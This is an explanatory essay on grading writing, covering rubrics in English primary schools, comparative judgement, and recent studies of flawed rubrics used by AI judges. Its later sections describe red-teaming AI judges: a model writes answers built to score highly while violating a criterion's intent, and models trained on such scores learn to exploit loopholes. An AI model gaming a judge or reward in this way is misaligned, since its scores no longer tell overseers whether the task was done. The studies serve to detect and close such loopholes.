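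The agency had said the framework was not meant to guide classroom practice. But when a pupil wrote a fine story that lacked a required feature, the teacher had a strong reason to set another task that would produce it. HFL Education's *Very particular weakness* (2018), written by an adviser to schools, describes the old approach as "grammar/punctuation bingo". No More Marking, a British company that runs writing assessments, reports in *How to write a good rubric (for humans and AI)* that very prescriptive writing rubrics encourage short, basic pieces, because every extra sentence is another chance to make a mistake. Both accounts come from people who work with schools, and neither measures how much teaching changed.

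After a public consultation in 2017, the Standards and Testing Agency loosened the rule. Its *2017 to 2018 teacher assessment frameworks* let teachers overlook "a particular weakness" if it would otherwise prevent an accurate judgment of the pupil's writing. The top standard in *KS2 teacher assessment frameworks* now requires pupils to use punctuation correctly and, when necessary, precisely for effect. According to a note, not every punctuation mark has to appear.

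The new guidance still stopped short of "best fit", the older approach of choosing the level that best describes a pupil overall. Teachers had to decide for themselves when a weakness was particular enough to ignore, and some called the guidance "as clear as mud". In a Twitter poll by a headteacher, more than four in five teachers doubted that the system would produce "honest and accurate" results. Such a poll mostly reaches people who already follow the argument, but it shows that discretion brought back the worry about consistency that strict rules were meant to remove.

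The agency kept the looser rule. The government warned in *Teacher assessment frameworks at the end of key stage 2* that judgments under the new framework are not directly comparable with the old ones. Results therefore cannot show whether the looser rule made marking more accurate. The government left the arrangements unchanged for 2025–26 and put later ones under review.

### Comparative judgement

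In comparative judgement, a marker reads two scripts and decides which is better, without using a checklist. A program combines many such decisions into a scale. The method is the human counterpart of rubric-free judging by AI. Louis Thurstone, an American specialist in psychological measurement, developed the theory behind it in the 1920s.

The program gives each script a number for its quality. In a common version of the method, if scripts A and B have qualities a and b, then

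probability that a marker prefers A = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b))

Two equally good scripts each have a 50% chance of winning. If one script is one unit better than the other, it should win about 73% of the time, and if it is two units better, about 88%. The program finds the scores that make the markers' actual decisions most likely. The exam board AQA notes in *Comparative Judgement* that a single bad decision has a limited effect on a script's score because many examiners judge each script.

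No More Marking, which sells comparative judgement to schools, argues in *What is Comparative Judgement and why does it work?* that people are much better at comparing things than at placing them on a fixed scale. In its demonstration, people identify shades of purple. Most get under half right when they judge each shade alone, and all of them right when they compare. One reader objected that nobody has practised assigning numbers to purples, while teachers have spent years judging writing. Stronger evidence comes from England's exam regulator, Ofqual, which, by the company's account, found that comparative judgement was as accurate as having two people mark each script and took half the time.

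The method requires several readings of every script, and students learn where their work ranks but not why. A ranking also doesn't show whether the best script is good enough to pass, so assessors have to link the ranking to scripts of known standard. The method is also poorly suited to finding a single fatal error, because markers can prefer a script for its other merits.

AI judges reduce the time people spend reading. No More Marking first asked language models to mark scripts one at a time, but the models made baffling errors and often disagreed with people. The company then had the models compare pairs of scripts. It now recommends that AI make 90% of the judgments, which still leaves two human readings of each script. For a class of 30, people make 30 judgments, which take about 15 minutes at half a minute each. If people made all the judgments, the same class would take about two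 and a half hours.

No More Marking's *AI is uncannily good at judging writing* gives results for about 70,000 scripts by pupils aged 11 to 14 at 177 British schools. Teachers made 133,983 decisions, and the AI judges agreed with 83% of them. Two people typically agree about 85% of the time, and guessing would produce 50% agreement. Half of the disagreements involved scripts no more than 15 points apart on a scale that runs from roughly 300 to 700. Only 324 disagreements involved gaps of more than 80 points. The company attributes the very large disagreements to human error, often because a teacher had marked down good writing in bad handwriting.

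*The black box of AI assessment* (Christodoulou, 2026) supports the same conclusion. It reports agreement of 82% to 83%, and AI scores that rise with pupils' age along the expected curve. Christodoulou, the company's director of education, also tried to think of ways to fool the AI judges and could not find one. An experiment with outsiders would be stronger evidence, and she lists attempts to trick the system as future work. Such tests matter because E-rater agreed well with human raters until people wrote essays to fool it.

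*AI not yet good enough to mark university essays* (2026), by a team led by the University of Cambridge with no stake in the company, reports a less encouraging result. Three leading AI systems graded more than 750 undergraduate essays and matched the human degree class only about half the time. They often misjudged the best and worst work, and the researchers concluded that they rewarded style over substance. The researchers asked the systems for grades, so the study does not test comparative judgement. University essays also require more specialist knowledge than a 12-year-old's story.

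### Agreement and what it can cost

Markers agree most easily when the task is simple. Christodoulou gives the example of a ten-word spelling test. Nearly every marker would give it the same score, but the score is a poor measure of how well a child writes. Comparative judgement improves agreement by combining many opinions, without narrowing the task. AI judges agree with each other more than human judges do, but Christodoulou points out that a system that measured only essay length would also be very consistent.

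No More Marking had an AI model check the factual claims in a sample drawn from about 4,000 school essays on the Battle of Hastings. Essays with more false statements got higher scores on average. One of the best essays dated the battle to February 1066 instead of October, while one of the worst had no factual errors but was very short. Teachers and AI judges both preferred the first. The company's explanation is that ambitious pupils write more and so make more mistakes. That is plausible, but the company gives no figures that separate the number of errors from essay length.

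It recommends testing facts in a separate quiz, where every pupil faces the same questions, and judging the essay as a whole. If a strict essay rubric penalizes wrong dates, a pupil who doesn't know a date can avoid the penalty by leaving it out. *Criterion-referenceability determines LLM-as-a-judge validity across physics assessment formats* (Yeadon, Hardy and colleagues, 2026) supports matching the marking method to the task. The study compared AI and human marking of exam questions, essays and scientific plots, and concluded that the validity of AI marking depends on whether explicit criteria can determine the quality of the work.

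Medical advice from a chatbot is open-ended like an essay, but the person who asked may act on any false statement in it. A separate quiz on drug doses would not ensure that a particular answer was safe, so the rubric has to check the facts in the answer itself, even if strict penalties encourage the model to write less.

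## An audit of published AI rubrics, and a test with planted flaws

Critics of school rubrics mostly argued from examples, but researchers at Snorkel AI, an American company that supplies data for training and testing AI models, have now counted flaws in AI rubrics. In April 2026, *RIFT* (Rubric Failure Mode Taxonomy), by Qi, Dickens and colleagues, listed flaws that experts had found in published rubrics. An expanded version, *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (Aich, Qi and colleagues, 2026), followed in October. For this version, the researchers deliberately damaged working rubrics and tested whether a program could identify what they had done.

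### Eight ways for a rubric to fail

The list came from experts' complaints about real rubrics. The researchers drew 85 rubrics from five public collections. People wrote or curated two of the collections, AdvancedIF and ResearchRubrics, and language models wrote the other three, WildChecklists, OpenRubrics and AutoRubrics. In the first round, three experts read 25 rubrics and wrote down whatever they thought was wrong. GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model, grouped the complaints into proposed categories, which the experts revised by hand. They then applied the categories to a new batch, noted which complaints didn't fit, and revised again. After four rounds and 255 annotations, they agreed that reading more rubrics no longer revealed new kinds of flaw.

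The April version has eight categories:

| Flaw | What is wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Subjective | The verdict depends on the marker's taste | A summary must be "clear and sufficiently detailed" |
| Non-atomic (compound) | One item bundles several requirements, with no partial credit | 10 points for a summary that is clear, accurate, comprehensive, concise and engaging |
| Ungrounded | The marker has to check a fact but has no answer key, source or procedure | "Totals are correct", for 30 invoices, without the totals |
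| Misaligned or rigid | The criterion tests the wrong thing, or accepts only one of several good answers | A haiku about winter must include five academic citations |
| Missing criteria | No criterion covers something the task requires | The task is a 200-word email with a subject line, and the rubric covers only tone, grammar and spelling |
| Hackable | An answer can reach the top score by adding more of something easy to count | 5 points for ten pros and 5 for ten cons, relevant or not |
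| Low signal | The rubric is too generic to separate good answers from bad ones | "Responds to the user's question" |
| Redundant | Several criteria score the same merit | 5 points each for "clear writing", "clarity of prose" and "easy to understand" |

Each category has rules that distinguish it from similar ones. "Totals are correct" is ungrounded because the marker doesn't have the correct totals, but it isn't subjective, because the wording is clear. A criterion can also depend on another without being redundant. A data file must be in a valid format before it can contain the right fields, but the two checks cover different things. A criterion is redundant if deleting it changes the points but leaves nothing unchecked.

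The experts' labels had an average Cohen's kappa of 0.64 (0 is chance agreement, 1 is perfect). Three leading language models agreed less with each other when they applied the same definitions to 50 other rubrics, with an average kappa between 0.24 and 0.49 for each pair. On hackability, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 gave the same verdict on 92% of the rubrics, yet their kappa was 0. Hackable rubrics were so rare that two markers who hardly ever used the label would agree about that often by chance.

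### Vague wording and over-strict criteria

Human-written and model-written rubrics tended to fail in different ways. The experts found subjective wording in 86.7% of the model-written rubrics and 52.6% of the human-written ones. They found misaligned or rigid criteria in 20.0% of the model-written rubrics and 63.2% of the human-written ones. Qi and colleagues concluded that models cover a task broadly but imprecisely, while people write more precise criteria that can be misaligned or too rigid.

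A likely reason is that an expert often writes a rubric with a particular good answer in mind. Some features of that answer are essential, while others are just how this expert would have done it. A model given only the question is more likely to rely on general qualities such as clarity and depth.

The percentages are rough, though. They are consistent with counts of 10 and 12 out of 19 human-written rubrics, and 26 and 6 out of 30 model-written ones, so changing two verdicts could move either human figure by more than 10 points. The collections also differ in length. Rubrics in ResearchRubrics average 1,059 words, while the three model-written collections average between 68 and 145, and a longer rubric has more places to be too strict, whoever wrote it.

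Over-strict criteria take points from good answers, whereas most of the other flaws in the table, such as hackable or redundant criteria, usually give weak answers too many points. For example, if the task is to write a Python program that reads a table from a file, a rubric that requires the popular add-on library pandas will fail correct programs that use Python's built-in module. A criterion can also be too rigid if it demands an exact phrase, a fixed order of sections, or a precise figure where a range would do. Some rubrics take points off for sensible caveats.

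A strict criterion is appropriate when the task calls for it. For example, field names must be exactly right if another program will read the output. A marker therefore has to read a criterion alongside the task to tell whether it is too rigid. Requirements that the task never stated also cause trouble in tests of AI agents that use websites. Rigid criteria caused the same problem in England's primary schools, where a good story could fail because it lacked a particular punctuation mark.

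Fixing a vague criterion can easily produce a rigid one. Replacing "explains the term clearly" with "defines the term in the first sentence" removes the vagueness, but a clear explanation that opens with an example will now fail. Under the RIFT definitions, a criterion may keep a subjective word as long as the rubric gives examples or a rule for applying it. For instance, the rule could count an explanation as clear if it defines the term and gives one example.

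### Automatic detectors

Expert reading is slow and expensive, so Qi and colleagues also tried to detect the flaws automatically in the 50 test rubrics. One detector was a language model that received the flaw definitions and named the flaws it found. Three other detectors measured what happened when judges used the rubric. The first measured how well different raters agreed. The second measured how often three cheaper models agreed with GPT-5.2 on which of two answers was better. The third measured how much the rubric scores varied across four answers that GPT-5 mini wrote to the same question.

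The researchers compared the detectors with the experts' labels using a measure called F1, which punishes both false alarms and misses:

F1 = 2 × hits / (2 × hits + false alarms + misses)

The best result was 0.861, for subjective wording. The classifying model scored 0.000 on hackable rubrics, meaning it correctly identified none of them.

The 0.861 sounds much better than it is. Of the 48 rubrics for which all three behavior-based detectors had results, 35 had subjective wording. A program that simply flagged every rubric would make 35 hits, 13 false alarms and no misses, for an F1 of 70/83, or 0.843. Two of the three behavior-based detectors scored exactly that. The same calculation for the other flaws gives a fairer idea of what these three detectors added:

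| Flaw | Rubrics with it (of 48) | F1 from flagging everything | Best F1 of the three detectors | Best AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subjective | 35 | 0.843 | 0.854 | 0.640 |
| Compound | 22 | 0.629 | 0.667 | 0.581 |
| Ungrounded | 21 | 0.609 | 0.717 | 0.644 |
| Missing criteria | 19 | 0.567 | 0.585 | 0.599 |
| Misaligned or rigid | 18 | 0.545 | 0.563 | 0.537 |
| Low signal | 16 | 0.500 | 0.525 | 0.543 |
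| Redundant | 12 | 0.400 | 0.467 | 0.556 |
| Hackable | 4 | 0.154 | 0.400 | 0.807 |

AUC is the probability that a detector ranks a randomly chosen flawed rubric above a randomly chosen sound one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. It is more trustworthy here than F1, which depends on the threshold above which the detector flags a rubric. The researchers chose the threshold that worked best on the same rubrics they were testing. They acknowledged that this could overstate performance and reported AUC for that reason. Even the AUC figures are slightly inflated, because the researchers scored a detector that tended to rank sound rubrics above flawed ones as if it had ranked them the other way round. The only high AUC, 0.807 for hackable rubrics, is based on four cases.

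For most of the flaws, watching judges use a rubric revealed very little about what was wrong with it. Some of these flaws shouldn't be expected to give judges any trouble. For example, every judge can agree that an answer lists ten pros and ten cons, even if the rubric is wrong to reward that.

### Planting the flaws

The flaws in real rubrics are also uncertain, since even the experts' labels agreed only moderately well. Aich and colleagues therefore planted flaws themselves, starting with 60 rubrics that specialists had written for two benchmarks. GDPval consists of professional work such as reports and reviews, and Terminal-Bench consists of programming and security tasks that an AI agent carries out with typed commands.

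They also revised the list of flaws, which now has nine categories. They split misaligned and rigid into separate categories, dropped low signal, and added miscalibrated weighting, which covers rubrics whose points don't match the importance of the requirements.

A language model planted most of the flaws, following instructions for one flaw at a time. It had to stay on the criterion's topic. For example, a subjective version of the drug criterion "states that the adult dose is 5 mg once a day" might read "gives appropriate dosing advice", and an ungrounded version might read "states the correct dose". A rigid version might require the dose to appear in the first sentence, and a hackable one might require only a heading called "Dosage". To make a rubric redundant, the model added a paraphrase of the criterion. To make it compound, the model merged the criterion with another one. For the missing-criteria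 flaw, a program deleted the criterion. The total number of points stayed the same throughout.

The researchers planted each of eight flaws in about half the criteria of all 60 rubrics, which gave 480 damaged rubrics. For 15 of the 60, they also made versions with each flaw in roughly a quarter and in roughly three quarters of the criteria, which added another 240. They planted the ninth flaw, bad weighting, separately in 105 rubrics.

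### Lawshe's ratio

To measure the damage, Aich and colleagues borrowed a statistic from the psychologist C. H. Lawshe, who proposed it in 1975 for choosing the items of a test or questionnaire. A panel of specialists rates each item as essential, useful but not essential, or not necessary. As Ayre and Scally (2014), in *Critical values for Lawshe's content validity ratio*, explain, the content validity ratio depends only on how many of them choose "essential":

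content validity ratio = (nₑ − N/2) / (N/2)

Here nₑ is the number of panelists who call the item essential and N is the size of the panel. The ratio is +1 if everyone does, 0 if exactly half do, and −1 if nobody does. If four of five panelists call a criterion essential, the ratio is (4 − 2.5)/2.5, or 0.6.

| Panelists (of 5) who say "essential" | Ratio | Chance of at least this many if each tosses a coin |
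|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.0 | 3% |
| 4 | 0.6 | 19% |
| 3 | 0.2 | 50% |
| 2 | −0.2 | 81% |
| 1 | −0.6 | 97% |
| 0 | −1.0 | 100% |

Lawshe wanted test makers to keep an item only if there was at most a 5% chance that the panel would agree that much by luck. Ayre and Scally recalculated his table of minimum values and confirmed that a panel of five has to be unanimous. A panel of ten needs nine votes, and a panel of 40 needs only 26. In their weighting analysis, Aich and colleagues treat a criterion as core if Lawshe's ratio is above 0, which takes three votes of five. If panelists voted by coin toss, an item would pass that test half the time.

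Their panel was also simulated. For each task, a program wrote one-line profiles of five imaginary experts from the task's instructions, without access to the rubric, and GPT-5.5 rated the criteria once in the role of each. A task about reviewing how an ambulance service handled heart attacks had a medical director, a senior paramedic, a cardiologist, a compliance officer and a documentation auditor. The researchers used the same five profiles for the original rubric and all its damaged versions, so a change in the ratings could not come from a change of panel.

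The researchers computed 17 signals for each rubric, including the average ratio over all its criteria, the number of criteria, their average relevance to the task, how many strayed from the task's subject, and a score for redundancy.

### What gave the flaws away

This table shows which signal changed most for each planted flaw when the flaw affected about half the criteria. The last column gives the average change from the original rubric, in standard deviations.

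| Planted flaw | Signal | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Hackable | Average content validity ratio | −2.83 |
| Rigid | Average content validity ratio | −2.04 |
| Misaligned | Average content validity ratio | −1.85 |
| Compound | Number of criteria (3.9 fewer) | −2.47 |
| Missing criteria | Number of criteria (7.3 fewer) | −2.30 |
| Redundant | Number of criteria (7.3 more) | +2.30 |
| Ungrounded | Relevance | −0.32 |

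The hackable, rigid and misaligned versions were easy to spot because the imaginary experts stopped calling the criteria essential. For example, a heading called "Dosage" is plainly not essential to safe advice. The ratio fell further as the researchers spoiled more criteria. Their fitted line for hackable criteria implies a drop of about 0.4 when a quarter of a rubric is spoiled and nearly 1.2 when three quarters is, on a 2-unit scale. The ratio also fell with models other than GPT-5.5. Three models from Anthropic and Google rescored the original rubrics and these three kinds of damaged rubric, and the changes were of similar size (−2.51, −1.89 and −2.24).

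Rigid and misaligned criteria were harder to tell apart from each other than from sound ones, because both lowered the ratio by a similar amount. However, misaligned rubrics also had more criteria rated irrelevant to the task, while rigid criteria remained relevant.

Ungrounded criteria barely changed any signal, at any level of damage. "States the correct dose" is as relevant and essential as "states that the adult dose is 5 mg once a day", so a panel that rates importance has no reason to rate it lower. The missing figure becomes a problem only when a judge later has to apply the criterion. Subjective wording also had little effect beyond a slight drop in relevance.

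The researchers then trained a simple classifier to identify the planted flaw from the 17 signals. It was right 75.0% of the time, compared with 56.7% for a frontier model that read the rubric and named the flaw directly. Random guessing among the eight flaws would be right 12.5% of the time. The classifier caught 78% of the 60 ungrounded rubrics, while the model caught none. The classifier detected this flaw from a slight fall in relevance without a collapse in the content validity ratio. Ungrounded rubrics account for about half of the classifier's lead.

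But the classifier worked from the change between each damaged rubric and its original, while the model saw a single rubric without the original and could also answer that nothing was wrong. Having the original makes three of the eight flaws almost trivial to recognize by counting criteria. Deletion removes half of them, merging in pairs removes a quarter, and duplication increases the number by half.

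A developer who has just written a rubric has no clean version to subtract, and wouldn't need the classifier if a clean version existed. So the 75.0% is best read as evidence that different flaws leave different traces. It doesn't measure how often the classifier would correctly diagnose an ordinary rubric.

Part of the method may still work without an original. If you pick one hackable rubric and one clean rubric at random, from different tasks, the hackable one has the lower average ratio 87% of the time, compared with 85% for rigid rubrics and 82% for misaligned ones. A low ratio could therefore serve as a general warning that the criteria test the wrong things, though it wouldn't show which flaw they have. Planted flaws are probably easier to spot than natural ones, since the model that wrote them was given the flaw's definition and applied it to half the rubric. Real rubrics usually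 mix several flaws, and a writer may accidentally reward length in just one criterion out of fifteen. Another way to find such loopholes is to have a model try to write bad answers that score well.

### Why merging criteria looks like an improvement

Merging criteria into compound ones raised the rubric's weighted relevance by 1.50 standard deviations, even though compound criteria are a flaw. The increase grew as the researchers merged more criteria.

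Weighted relevance has the same formula as a rubric score, with each criterion's relevance rating in place of the judge's verdict. Suppose the panel rates relevance from 1 to 5. In the drug rubric, the correct dose carries 5 points and gets a rating of 5, while plain language carries 1 point and gets a rating of 2. The weighted relevance of the pair is (5 × 5 + 1 × 2)/6, or 4.5. If the rubric merges the two into "states in plain language that the adult dose is 5 mg once a day", worth 6 points, a rater who sees the dose will probably still give it a 5. The weighted relevance then rises to 5, because the point for plain language now gets the same rating as the dose.

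Meanwhile the rubric has become worse, because an answer that gives the right dose in medical jargon used to earn 5 of the 6 points and now earns none. Aich and colleagues warn that anyone can raise a rubric's score on a quality measure based on average relevance by merging criteria, without making any of them better. If developers used such a measure to choose among rubrics written by a model, they would tend to pick those with compound criteria.

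### Weights that run backwards

A rubric can have miscalibrated weights even if every criterion is sound. One way to look for the flaw is failure score retention, the share of the score that an answer keeps when it fails an essential requirement and meets all the others:

failure score retention = (total weight − weight of the failed requirement) / total weight

Aich and colleagues illustrate the flaw with a memo recommending whether to freeze a project called Palisade for external review. In a bad rubric, the correct filename, a technical figure and clear headings are worth 5 points each, and the recommendation itself is worth 1. A memo with the wrong recommendation still scores 15 of 16 points, or 94%. In a better rubric, the recommendation is worth 5 points, the figure 3 and the filename 1, so the same memo scores 4 of 9 points, or 44%.

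Retention can also be high because a rubric is long. The original rubrics averaged about 15 criteria, judging by how many disappeared when the researchers deleted half. With equal weights, an answer that fails the most important of 15 criteria keeps 93% of the score, almost as much as the bad memo. In such a rubric, ordering the weights correctly helps less than giving a failing grade to any answer that misses a critical criterion, as the legal and financial rubrics in PRBench do.

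So the researchers also compared how the weights and the panel's ratings ranked the criteria. A rubric is well ordered if the criteria with the most points are also the ones that most panelists call essential. In the bad Palisade rubric, the order is reversed. The researchers could make this comparison for 48 of the 60 original rubrics. In 10 of those 48, more of the score went to the requirements that the panel thought less essential.

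These same rubrics were the clean versions in the planted-flaw test, where "clean" meant only that no flaws had been added. If the finding is right, about a fifth of the scoreable rubrics from two well-known benchmarks give the most weight to the wrong things. An agent could fail at a task's main purpose and still score well, and a model trained on those scores would learn to neglect that purpose.

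However, specialists set those weights, and the panel that disagreed with them was a single language model, GPT-5.5, playing five roles, so it isn't obvious that the specialists were wrong about what is essential. A specialist may have split an essential requirement into several criteria that each carry few points but add up to a large total. Comparing single criteria would then make the weights look backwards. A specialist may also have given extra points to a requirement they know most people get wrong, to separate good work from average work.

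In the planted-flaw experiment, the researchers knew what had changed, so the panel only had to react consistently to the change. But the panel has to be right about what matters if its judgments are used to conclude that a human expert's weights are backwards.

### How far to trust a simulated panel

Some evidence suggests that simulated experts do judge importance sensibly. *Synthetic Content Validation of Pediatric Trust Instruments Using Persona-Driven Large Language Models* (Boone, Loban and colleagues, 2026) compared model panels with human ones on two questionnaires about trust between doctors and the families of sick children. The models played roles such as surgeon, emergency doctor and parent. The human and simulated panels agreed about whether an item was relevant for 89% to 100% of the items.

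That agreement was fairly easy to reach, because both panels thought nearly every item was relevant. The backward-weights finding depends on ranking the items, and a panel can be good at recognizing relevant items but poor at ranking them. The simulated experts also gave higher average ratings than the humans in six of eight comparisons, though only one of the differences was statistically significant. The human panel removed an item about the doctor's honesty, by four votes of seven, even though it had excellent relevance scores, because it overlapped with another about being transparent.

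The more serious doubt is whether five personas give five independent opinions. In the second stage of that study, a single model, Claude Sonnet 4, played all the experts, much as GPT-5.5 did for Aich and colleagues. Its personas agreed perfectly (kappa 1.00) on three of the four parts of the questionnaires and had a kappa of 0.87 on the fourth, while the human experts' kappas were between 0.67 and 0.80. Boone and colleagues suggest that the personas stay anchored to the same underlying model whatever their roles.

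*The Chameleon's Limit* (2026) reports a similar result. It gave each of several models 1,144 personas and compared their answers to personality and moral questions with those of 2,058 people. The simulated populations gathered in a few clusters near the human average and left the extremes empty, and adding more personas did not fill the gaps. However, a model that produced little variety on one task could produce a lot on another.

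Even separate models are less independent than they look. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine models labeled items with known answers, and on 5.1% of the items all nine were wrong. If their errors had been independent, that should have happened on less than one item in the whole set. A standard formula converts this overlap into a number of independent votes:

independent votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)r)

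Here k is the number of judges and r is the average correlation between their errors. Nine judges with a correlation of 0.391 are equivalent to 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2, independent judges. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that ten judges were equivalent to about 3.5 independent ones. Using different prompt styles or model families did not remove the shared errors.

If the five personas' errors were only as correlated as those of the nine separate models, the panel would have about two independent votes (5/2.564, or 1.95). Personas of one model are probably more correlated than that, so the number is probably lower. Lawshe's rule treats five "essential" votes as convincing because five independent people would rarely agree by chance. Five personas of one model might agree just because they share the same interpretation of the task, which could be mistaken.

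The rescoring by models from Anthropic and Google confirmed that the average ratio falls when someone spoils a rubric, but that does not establish the order of importance among the criteria in an undamaged one. Until human specialists rate the criteria in the ten rubrics, the safest conclusion is that the rubric writers and GPT-5.5 disagreed about what mattered most. That is still a good reason to recheck the weights, which would take little work for only ten rubrics.

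## Vague rubrics meant for every prompt

Suppose a shop lets customers return electronics within 30 days, but its chatbot politely tells a customer that the limit is 60. A judge whose rubric asks for "helpful, factual, and clear" answers may give that reply a high score, because it is fluent and the rubric doesn't require checking the number. *PReMISE* (Roy, Pujari and colleagues, 2026), a study from Amazon, uses this made-up case to introduce the problem of reusable rubrics, which developers apply to many different prompts.

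A rubric written for one question could avoid the mistake by stating "30 days", just as the drug rubric could state "5 mg once a day". A reusable rubric can't contain the facts of every question, so its wording has to be general, which easily makes it vague. A bad criterion also does more damage in a reusable rubric, because it affects every answer that developers score with it.

### An audit of six rubric sources

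Roy and colleagues compared rubrics from six automatic methods. Five, including their own, derive criteria from preference data, which pairs two answers to the same prompt and labels the better one. The sixth, AgentEval, starts from a description of the task. They ran every method on four preference datasets (HH-RLHF, UltraFeedback, HelpSteer3 and Arena-Expert-5K).

The methods produced very different rubrics. AgentEval gave the same four criteria for every dataset: helpfulness, accuracy, clarity and relevance. Auto-Rubric often produced criteria that fit only one prompt, such as a criterion about an oven that can hold a 10-pound turkey. In the Amazon method, a model lists 5 to 15 differences between the two answers in each of 1,000 pairs, then merges similar items over several rounds until about 20 general criteria remain, such as stating the main answer in the first sentence.

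The audit covered four properties:

- For structure, three judges voted on whether each criterion passed five checks, such as testing only one thing and having a clear scope.
- For reliability, the researchers measured whether different judges gave similar scores, whether one judge repeated its own verdicts, and whether paraphrasing a criterion changed the scores.
- For preference fit, they measured how often a judge using the rubric chose the answer labeled as better.
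- For resistance to exploitation, they attacked each criterion.

The attack used three models. Kimi K2 Thinking read a criterion and wrote 500 answers that were supposed to score highly while violating its intent. DeepSeek-V3, the judge, scored each answer from 0 to 10. Mistral Large 3 then checked the answers that scored 7 or more, without seeing the scores, and labeled each one as genuine or as an exploit. The result is the Verified Fool Rate:

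Verified Fool Rate = (attempts that score at least 7 and that the checker labels as exploits) / (all attempts)

If 300 of the 500 attempts score at least 7, and the checker labels 232 of those as exploits, the rate is 232/500, or 46.4%.

This table gives the main results, averaged over the four datasets. Agreement again runs from 0 (chance) to 1 (perfect).

| Source | Structure (out of 5) | Agreement between judges | Fool rate | Accuracy on preferences |
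|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentEval | 3.38 | 0.58 | 33% | 68.2% |
| Auto-Rubric | 3.94 | 0.32 | 30% | 68.7% |
| AutoRule | 2.12 | 0.51 | 50% | 68.2% |
| CritiQ | 4.40 | 0.36 | 44% | 68.1% |
| Inverse CAI | 3.44 | 0.56 | 52% | 67.5% |
| PReMISE, before repairs | 4.21 | 0.53 | 46% | 65.0% |

No source led on every measure. CritiQ had the best structure, AgentEval the highest agreement, and Auto-Rubric the lowest fool rate and the highest accuracy. AutoRule's structure was poor because many of its rules are compound. One requires plain language, concrete examples and analogies.

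High agreement did not imply resistance to exploitation. On HH-RLHF, judges agreed almost equally well when they used AgentEval's criteria (0.811) and Inverse CAI's (0.805). Yet the fool rate was 30% for AgentEval and 69% for Inverse CAI. Judges that read a loose criterion in the same way will agree about an answer that exploits it. (The fool rate uses only DeepSeek-V3's scores, so the audit doesn't show how many of the other judges the same answers would have fooled.)

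"Helpfulness" and "clarity" were harder to exploit than the more specific criteria from PReMISE. Roy and colleagues explain that a specific criterion gives an attacker a precise target. If a criterion asks for claims based on evidence, the attacker can add citations and technical terms that support nothing. "Helpfulness" doesn't set a particular requirement that an attacker could fake.

But this also biases the fool rate in favor of vague criteria, because the checker can confirm a violation only if it can tell what the criterion was meant to require, and "helpfulness" rules out very little. AgentEval's 33% is therefore weak evidence that vague criteria are safer. Inverse CAI also doesn't fit the explanation, since it had only two to four broad criteria per dataset and the highest fool rate.

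Auto-Rubric's rate is low for the simpler reason that its average criterion applied to only 3% of UltraFeedback prompts, compared with 58% for PReMISE. Criteria that rarely apply are hard to exploit, but they are no use as a general rubric.

### Dropping criteria that point the wrong way

PReMISE originally favored criteria on which the two answers in a pair often differed, but the better answer doesn't necessarily score higher on such criteria. For example, answers often differ in length, but the shorter one may be preferred only about half the time. The first repair scores both answers in each pair on every criterion and drops any criterion on which the preferred answer doesn't score higher often enough. The judges' average accuracy rose from 65.0% to 68.6%.

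Most of that gain came from UltraFeedback. Averaged over the study's three judges and two prompt formats, accuracy rose by about 10.6 percentage points on that dataset and by only one or two points on each of the others. UltraFeedback is also the only one of the datasets whose labels came from an AI model rather than from people. At least one criterion in its original rubric, a requirement for exactly three bullet points in every category, did not belong in a general rubric.

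The comparison with judges that had no rubric is also sobering. These are the accuracies when judges gave a single verdict on each pair:

| Judge | No rubric | PReMISE, original | PReMISE, after dropping criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 67.8% | 65.2% | 68.6% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 70.3% | 67.9% | 70.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 66.4% | 63.6% | 65.8% |

The original rubric made all three judges less accurate, and repairing it returned them to roughly their accuracy with no rubric. Rubrics from the other sources did not do much better than no rubric either. This may explain how Auto-Rubric had the highest accuracy with criteria that seldom applied, since the judges could ignore them and assess the answers as they would without a rubric.

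Dropping criteria did little to reduce exploitation, lowering the fool rate only from 46.4% to 43.2%. It also made the rubric less general. On UltraFeedback, the share of criteria that applied to a typical prompt fell from 58% to 34%.

### Rewriting criteria to close loopholes

The second repair keeps the criteria and edits their wording. A model receives a criterion together with examples of answers that the judge wrongly accepted or rejected, and proposes changes from a fixed list of seven types. Three of them add a rule to the criterion:

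- A scope limit says when the criterion applies. A criterion about complete code, for instance, gives 0 if the user didn't ask for code.
- A do-not-reward clause names something that earns no credit, such as headings and bullet points that add no meaning.
- A score cap limits the damage from a serious fault. An answer with a false claim might get at most 2 out of 5 for accuracy, however good the rest is.

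Other edits split a compound criterion or replace abstract words with things a judge can observe. To keep the criteria short and reusable, Roy and colleagues capped each one at 150 words, two do-not-reward clauses and one scope limit, and allowed no topic-specific examples. They accepted an edit only if it lowered the fool rate on separate data without reducing reliability.

One of their examples combines observable wording with a score cap. The wording of the new version is paraphrased here:

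| Before | After |
|---|---|
| The answer "demonstrates strong reasoning ability and logical thinking", with higher scores for deeper engagement. | The answer states its assumptions, including hidden ones, shows the intermediate steps and draws a conclusion that follows. It gets at most 2 out of 5 if a step contradicts a premise or the conclusion doesn't follow. |

Two judges may have different ideas of "strong reasoning", but both can look for a missing step. The cap also stops a tidy layout from making up for a broken argument. An attacker can still write a worthless answer that lists assumptions and steps, but it will now score well only if the judge misses the error.

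Rewriting reduced the fool rate from 46.4% to 36.0%, with decreases on all four datasets. Agreement between judges (0.531 to 0.519) and accuracy on preferences (65.0% to 64.9%) barely changed. Choosing edits for the lowest fool rate, regardless of reliability, reduced it further, to 29.9%, but agreement dropped to 0.488.

A score cap for false claims would also limit the 60-day reply's score if the judge can see the shop's policy. Putting the policy in the rubric would make the rubric no longer reusable, so developers have to include the policy with the prompt.

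### What the remaining 36% means

After the rewriting, 36% of deliberate attempts to exploit a criterion still succeeded. These attempts were meant to find weaknesses, like the essays people wrote to fool e-rater, so they are much worse than a normal sample. The result therefore doesn't show how often the judge wrongly gives high scores to ordinary answers.

Each attempt also had to fool the judge on only one criterion. A real score combines up to about 20 criteria, and an answer that exploits one may lose points on others. For example, a padded answer that fakes evidence could score badly on a criterion that penalizes unnecessary content. So the fool rate for the whole rubric could be lower, but Roy and colleagues did not measure it.

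Training is a harder test, because a trick that works only occasionally can become common once it earns a reward. A rate of 36% leaves many tricks for a model to find. The study did not use its rubrics to train a model, so it doesn't show how many of these exploits a model would learn.

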